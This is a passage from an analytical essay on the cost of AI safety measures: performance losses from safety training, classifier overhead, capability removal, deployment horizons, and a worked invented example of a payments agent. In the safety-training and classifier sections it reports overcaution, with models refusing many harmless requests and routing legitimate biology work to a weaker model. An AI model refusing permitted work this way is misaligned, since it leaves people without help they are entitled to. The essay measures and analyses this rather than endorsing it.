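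Sun and colleagues also proved a bound on the performance tax itself, which the theorems about bandits don't provide. If d_t is the combined direction of training step t and η_t its size, the loss of reasoning performance is at most

(L/2)·[η_1²·‖d_1‖² + η_2²·‖d_2‖² + …].

L limits how fast the slope of reasoning performance can change as the model's parameters change. Calculating a figure from the bound requires knowing L for a model with billions of parameters. The bound also starts after a warm-up stage, which reduced the middle model's accuracy from 65.5% to 63.9%.

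The accuracy scores don't show whether the safety training reduced performance, because the new training also included mathematics and coding problems. A fair comparison would train the original models on the same problems without the safety training. The middle model's score on one coding test also fell by six points, a loss that an average can hide.

The training also made the middle model refuse more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The refusal rate rose from 4.67% to 47.67%, or to 22.33% if the training also included harmless examples. The accuracy scores appear to belong to the version that refused 47.67%, because its safety scores are the same. Ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals, since these requests were chosen to look suspicious. Sun and colleagues define the tax as lost reasoning performance and count improvements as zero, so even a large rise in false refusals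 might not appear in it.

### Filters that run on every request

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its traffic with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect harmful requests and answers. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. An updated version increased the computing required by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

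The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* increases computation by only about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It saves computation by reusing calculations that the main model makes anyway. A lightweight check of these calculations covers all traffic, and a classifier that needs more computation examines only what the check flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the lightweight check flagged about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial that began in December 2025.

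Suppose a developer spends $2 million once on alignment, and each use of the model costs one cent in computing. A classifier that adds 23.7% to the computing cost will have added another $2 million after about 844 million uses, and one that adds 1% will have done so after 20 billion. Beyond that point, as beyond a crossover horizon, the fixed cost matters less and less, and the recurring cost eventually makes up nearly the whole tax. Engineering cut the added cost per use from 23.7% to about 1%, but the total still grows with every request.

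### Paying in performance to avoid a delay

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers sent requests on sensitive subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some users were affected much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the independent tester Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the requests that Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%.

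The two pairs of scores show that the performance tax on the same product could be very different for a biologist and an accountant. Neither pair measures the full tax, which would require a comparison with the same model without its classifiers. Anthropic offered that model, with some safeguards lifted, only to selected partners.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted this tax, blocking almost all biology requests at launch, because developing more precise classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August, the company introduced classifiers that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

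Suppose the delay would have been 60 days, and that every session affected by the classifiers was worthless. With 5% of sessions affected, the broad classifiers took away the equivalent of three days of access to the model, while waiting would have taken away all 60. Most users were better off with the early release, but a biologist whose requests nearly all went to the weaker model gained little from it. The example also complicates the division between one-time and recurring taxes, because a tax on every use has a limited total if the developer removes it after two months.

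Customers may leave in the meantime, as Leike predicts. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). This is one person's account, and it doesn't include the number of customers who left.

### When alignment improves performance

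The performance tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. In one comparison, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, even though the larger model had examples in its prompt. Unaligned models were hard to use because they weren't trained to help.

If alignment makes each use more valuable by b, the gains cover a one-time cost of D after D/b uses. This is a break-even horizon like Zonlex's, and each use after it adds b to the net gain.

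The same model can have a negative tax by one measure and a positive one by another. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI removed most of that loss by mixing the kind of data GPT-3 was trained on into the alignment training. The preference comparison also doesn't measure the full tax of safety, because, as Leike notes, it left out content restrictions and other safety measures.

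### Is losing an ability on purpose a tax?

Some developers want their models to be worse at certain tasks. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of tasks on the company's hacking test, and the released version solved 81%.

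In the comparison described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot removed security-related material at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. For each test task, the model received the source code of a program with a known flaw and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, and removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over that score.

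By Leike's definition, the missing 9.5 points are a performance tax on hacking. But preventing attacks was the reason for removing the material, so counting the whole loss as a tax would treat the intended benefit as a harm. It makes more sense to count only the harm to legitimate work, such as a security team no longer being able to find a flaw in its own software, or a programmer getting worse help if the model's ordinary coding has declined. Constantin and Maier give the uncut version's score only on the hacking test, so we can't tell from their figures whether ordinary coding got worse.

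Leike similarly counts the restrictions on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a performance tax because they interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions became more popular, though he cautions that the products also differed in other ways.

The same distinction holds in the theory if the constraint forbids only harmful uses. Harmful work is then not part of the best allowed policy, so giving it up adds no regret, but refusing legitimate work does. In practice, the same ability is often useful for both. Anthropic can lift some safeguards for cyberdefenders it trusts, which gives them back some of the lost ability. Moonshot can't make such exceptions after releasing its weights, because attackers and defenders download the same model.

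### Where the comparison with bandits fails

A developer of language models has no fixed baseline for measuring the tax, unlike Zonlex, which has an old page and knows roughly what it earns. InstructGPT's tax is negative compared with an unaligned model that is hard to use, while s1.1's is positive compared with a reasoning model that already answers questions well. In a competitive market, the relevant comparison may be a rival's product, which changes with each release. The safeguards change too, so a measurement of the tax can be out of date within a couple of months.

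A bandit learner also receives a reward it can add up, as Zonlex can with its income. A language model produces right answers, wrong answers, harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and there is no agreed way to combine them into one number. A conservative constraint of 10% means little until someone decides how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Even counting these outcomes is difficult. Xie and colleagues used an AI system to judge whether answers were safe, and had to check some by hand because the judge made known errors.

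The most serious difference is that the safety training and classifiers measured here provide no guaranteed lower limit for a developer to enter into the budget, which Conservative UCB's safety check requires. Before each trial, Conservative UCB uses a range that contains the arm's true average with a known probability. A range can be calculated for a test score too. For s1.1's 58.59% on the 198 science questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, it is about seven points either way. But this range applies only to more questions of the same kind, and users ask other questions. Deb and colleagues' ranges for preference feedback do carry over to new items, because Deb and colleagues assume that quality is a weighted sum of known features. The safety training and classifiers come with no such assumption and no proved range for the next answer.

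## How long is the horizon of an AI deployment, and how should a decision use these results?

A one-time safety cost gets smaller per use only while people keep using what it paid for. Zonlex planned five years ahead, but a language model may be out of date within months. The length of the horizon depends on which event ends the deployment.

One such event is the release of a better model by the same developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, judging by the earliest retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which fall a year after release. Fable 5 was the newest model in its line for 84 days, and Fable 5.1 for 69. Google has moved even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes Neon, released on November 18, as Google DeepMind's fourth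 model in seven weeks. The four differ in price and speed, so they don't all replace one another, and Neon scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index. But Neon did replace the first of the four, Gemini 4 Argon, in the Gemini app when Argon was 49 days old, as *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

A model can also lose its advantage when a free alternative catches up. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model became available to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of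 the tasks that models can complete.

Old models stay available for much longer. Anthropic's list includes six retired models. Five lasted 12 to 16 months from the date in their names, and the sixth, Claude 3 Haiku, lasted just over two years. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists December 11 as the date OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 for developers, 16 months after its release. Other companies that offer a model may drop it sooner than its developer does. GitHub (2026) removed Claude Opus 4.6 from most of its coding assistant, Copilot, on September 1, less than seven months after the model came out, although Anthropic will keep it available until at least February 2027.

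A company that switches to every new model has a horizon of two or three months, while one that builds a product on a single model and leaves it alone may have a horizon of more than a year. Three years would be unusual, and the pace of AI progress makes it less likely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track this progress for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They use "time horizon" in a different sense, to mean the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On tasks that are largely about software, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows by a factor of 1.8 in 90 days. If the trend lasts for three years, the length will double ten times, so a customer who kept the same model would be passing up others that could handle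 tasks about 1,000 times as long.

The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. A company planning around a model's useful life should therefore try several horizons.

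### Dividing a one-time cost by the horizon

Let p be the permanent cost of safety as a share of the model's output, D the one-time cost in days of output, and H the horizon in days. Then

average tax = p + D/H.

Suppose a hypothetical model's safety measures permanently reduce its output by 1% and also cause a one-time loss equal to 30 days of output. Over three years, the average tax is 1% + 30/1,095, or 3.7%. If the model is used for only 90 days, the same measures impose an average tax of 1% + 30/90, or 34%.

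The formula can also be used to calculate the horizon at which a tax becomes tolerable. If the limit is the 10% that Leike thinks might be prohibitive in a competitive market, the model has to stay in use for 30/(0.10 − 0.01) = 333 days. None of the recent models stayed the newest for that long, but most of the retired Claude models stayed available for longer.

Faster progress would increase the tax. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a similar speed-up cut the invented model's life from 90 days to 45, its average tax would rise from 34% to 68%.

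### How much carries over to the next model?

These figures assume that the developer starts from scratch with each model. If two thirds of the work carries over, each later model needs only 10 days of work, and its average tax is 1% + 10/90, or 12%. The first model still has the full tax. Over twelve models, which is about three years, the average is 14%. The 3.7% applies only if the developer never has to repeat any of the work.

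Some evidence supports carry-over of this size. Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3. It collected prompts and examples of good answers, trained the model on them, collected people's comparisons of the model's answers, trained it further on those, and evaluated the result. Most steps depended on earlier ones and needed some debugging. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model within 3 months" because it could reuse much of the data and code.

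That is a two-thirds reduction, but in calendar time rather than money, and at one company. Three months is also the whole life of the invented model. A developer who releases a model every few weeks has to do most of the work in parallel, before or while the previous model is in use.

Leike warns against extrapolating from these figures, because at some point the same techniques will no longer align more capable models. People can't give useful feedback on work they struggle to evaluate, so developers will need AI systems to help them. When he wrote, the infrastructure for that was still in development. Suppose the old methods fail on every fourth model. The one-time work then averages (30 + 3 × 10)/4 = 15 days, and the average tax is 18%. The developer also has to notice the failure, and one who has scheduled 10 days of safety work and announced a release date has a strong incentive to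 believe that 10 days were enough.

### Millions of rounds a day

A popular service gets through rounds so quickly that a 90-day horizon may be long enough to cover a burn-in of hundreds of millions of rounds. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) shows how large the audience can be. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. If an average request used 10,000 tokens, that would be 4 billion requests a day.

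The table converts some of the earlier bounds into time. Each row uses the settings from the original calculation, so the figures for a real service would differ.

| Bound | Rounds | At 1,000 rounds a day | At 10 million a day | At 1 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed break-even for Conservative UCB | 66,000 | 66 days | 10 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Limit on CLUCB's baseline rounds | 470 million | 1,290 years | 47 days | 11 hours |
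| Limit on MaxInP-BC's fallbacks | 16.9 billion | 46,000 years | 4.6 years | 17 days |
| Crossover for MaxInP-BC's bound | 1.07 trillion | 2.9 million years | 290 years | 2.9 years |

A bound that is useless to a small shop can therefore be useful to a large platform, though not always. Even at 1 billion comparisons a day, the safety term in MaxInP-BC's bound would take about 220 years to fall to a tenth of the learning term.

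More traffic doesn't reduce the total loss. If each baseline round loses 0.1, 470 million of them lose 47 million, whether they take half a day or a thousand years. But a busy service spreads that loss over more rounds, so small deployments lose more per round on average.

A round also counts only if the learner gets feedback on it. Most chatbot users never rate an answer. If one user in 100 compares two answers once a day, a billion users provide 10 million comparisons a day instead of a billion, and 16.9 billion fallbacks take 4.6 years instead of 17 days. The customers of a company like Fireworks also run many different models for many purposes, so no single learner sees all of its traffic.

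### When more traffic doesn't help

Rare events take many uses to detect. If an event has probability q on each use, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. A million uses without an incident are therefore good evidence only that the rate is below 3 in a million. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows 30 incidents a day. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million uses without an incident, or three days of traffic. Those are real uses, so if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, about 300 incidents will happen in the three days.

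When feedback is slow, more traffic doesn't shorten the wait for it. Suppose a lender finds out after 30 days whether a borrower has made the first payment. At 10 million decisions a day, it makes 300 million before the first result comes in, and a conservative learner would have to make nearly all of them with the baseline. Similar problems affect AI training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has produced gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Developers find it harder to use for work such as picking the next research question, because nobody can define success exactly or check for it quickly.

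Long tasks also slow down feedback. Gemini 4 Neon took about 21 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. One copy running nonstop would finish about 6,200 such tasks in 90 days. To finish 470 million in that time, the developer would have to run 76,000 copies, and all of them would start their first task before any had finished one.

Conditions also change. Attackers find new methods, users bring new problems, and a new model may respond differently to the same instructions. If the developer can learn nothing about the next model from evidence about the current one, a 47-day burn-in takes up more than half of each model's 90-day life.

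Some steps, such as an outside review, a training course for staff or a negotiation with a regulator, take as long for a billion users as for a thousand. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and advises them to test the replacement well before the deadline. A hospital that needed all 60 days for testing would need them for every replacement, however many patients it treated.

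### Discounting, and rivals who don't wait

Most one-time costs come at the start, while the income they protect comes later. Companies usually count later income for less. If r is the daily discount rate, H days of steady output are worth

(1 − e^(−rH))/r

days at the start. At 10% a year, three years are worth 946 days rather than 1,095, which raises the average tax in the invented example from 3.7% to 4.2%. Over 90 days, the tax rises by less than half a percentage point.

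Obsolescence has a much larger effect. Suppose competition halves the value of a model's output every 90 days. Most of the value then comes in the first few months, so a long official lifetime doesn't help much. Even if the developer never retires the model, all its future output is worth only as much as 130 days of output at the initial value (90/ln 2), and the average tax is 24%.

This kind of discounting applies to the product's income, not to the harm it may cause. If harm were discounted at the same rate, an injury a year from now would count for only 6% as much as one today, even though an injury doesn't become less serious because the model that caused it is out of date.

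Delay loses a developer revenue even without competitors, since some customers would have paid to use the model in the meantime. Competitors can make the loss much larger. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, due in June, was still unreleased in early September. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook all of Google's models on Artificial Analysis's index, and Google's best model fell to tenth place. By mid-November Google was back in third with Neon. A company can evidently recover its rank in a few months, though the ranking doesn't measure how many customers it lost.

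How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends partly on whether rivals delay too. Suppose Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for 30 more days of safety work, and Moonshot had still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Anthropic's lead over open-weight models would have shrunk by 47%, from 64 days to 34. If Moonshot had also waited 30 days, the lead would have stayed at 64 days, and Anthropic would have lost only a month of sales. This calculation leaves out proprietary rivals such as OpenAI and Google, which could have taken customers in either case.

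This gives each developer a reason to delay only if the others do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for investors as a commitment to admit outside evaluators on its own but to slow down at the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic also argues in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A theorem about additive costs can't settle this kind of dispute, because the cost of a delay depends on other companies' release dates as well as on the developer's own learning.

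### A procedure

A company that has to decide on a safety measure can combine the theory with its own evidence in six steps:

1. **Fix the horizon.** Choose the date after which results no longer count, and convert the time until then into rounds with feedback. Repeat the calculation for a shorter and a longer horizon.
2. **Find the constants.** Put the company's own numbers into the full bound, including the terms that the rate leaves out. An affordable limit on the loss is enough to go ahead, but a vacuous bound, or one without its constants, settles nothing.
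3. **Measure at the scale of the decision.** Run the learner with and without the safety measure, on realistic tasks and at several lengths up to the full horizon.
4. **Calculate the crossover and break-even horizons.** The break-even horizon usually matters more to a company with a working baseline.
5. **Ask whether the burn-in repeats.** Work out which costs return with each new model, and how much of the earlier work will carry over.
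6. **Count the harm avoided.** Use the same period as for the costs, and add any harm that would last beyond it.

The third step matters because results from one setting may transfer badly to another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that METR's trend implies with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Some of the gap may come from differences in what the companies measured, but a buyer who relied on the extrapolation could greatly overestimate the length of tasks that AI can complete.

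Under the sixth step, a company's own accounts may leave out most of the harm. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Most of the people exposed to such risks are neither shareholders nor customers. A safety measure can therefore lose money for the developer at every realistic horizon and still benefit everyone else by more than it costs.

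### An invented case

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a day to its suppliers and wants an AI agent to take over the work. The staff who handle the payments now are the baseline. The agent would save 30 cents a payment, or $3,000 a day. For safety, it would ask a member of staff about unfamiliar payments and learn from the answers.

The company expects to replace the model every 90 days, so the horizon is 900,000 payments and the possible saving is $270,000. For the constants, it looks at Plaut and colleagues' theorem on learners that ask for help. If ten numbers describe a payment and every constant left out of the rate equals 1, the formula gives an upper limit of one question for roughly every two payments. At $2 a question, that many questions would cost almost $1 million. Someone who mistook this limit for a forecast would abandon the project.

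The company runs the agent on old records and answers its questions with what the staff did. The agent asks 7,600 questions in 90,000 payments and 24,000 in 900,000. Ten times as many payments lead to only about 3.2 times as many questions, so the number of questions grows roughly like √T. The questions cost $48,000 over the life of the model. The company also spends $60,000 on preparing the tests and one cent per payment on an automatic check. With or without the safety measure, the agent makes correctable mistakes while it learns. These mistakes cost $20,000 over the 90 days, and their cost also grows like √T.

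The one-time cost of $60,000 is three times the ordinary cost of learning. The two become equal only when the horizon is nine times as long, at 8.1 million payments or 810 days. By then the company will have replaced the model several times. But the safe agent overtakes the staff much earlier. After t days it has saved $2,900t, after paying for the automatic check, and it breaks even when

2,900t = 60,000 + 68,000·√(t/90),

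which happens after about 35 days. The 68,000 is the cost of questions and correctable mistakes combined.

That makes the safe agent better than the staff, but the company also has to compare it with an agent that doesn't ask questions. In the tests, such an agent permanently loses 40 payments over 90 days by sending them to the wrong account, at an average of $3,000 each. The safe agent loses only five, the same as the staff, so its questions avoid $105,000 of losses per model. For later models, the company can reuse two thirds of its preparation, but the agent has to ask its questions again.

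| | First model | Each later model |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tests | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Questions to staff | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Automatic checks | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Total cost of safety | $117,000 | $77,000 |
| Losses avoided | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Net effect | −$12,000 | +$28,000 |

With the first model alone, the safety measure costs the company $12,000 more than it saves. Over two models, the company comes out $16,000 ahead, and over four, or about a year, $72,000 ahead. If none of the preparation carried over, the company would lose $12,000 on each model. But if it kept the first model for 180 days, the avoided losses would double while the cost of questions rose by only 41%, leaving the company about $64,000 ahead even without any carry-over.

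The largest uncertainty is the risk of a loss that doesn't appear in the records. If an agent that never asks questions has a 1 in 50 chance per model of sending $5 million to a fraudster, and asking would prevent this, the expected benefit of asking rises by $100,000 per model, which covers the cost of the safety measure with the first model. Ninety days of old payments would probably include no such fraud, so the company would have to estimate the chance from other firms' experience or by trying to deceive the agent in tests.
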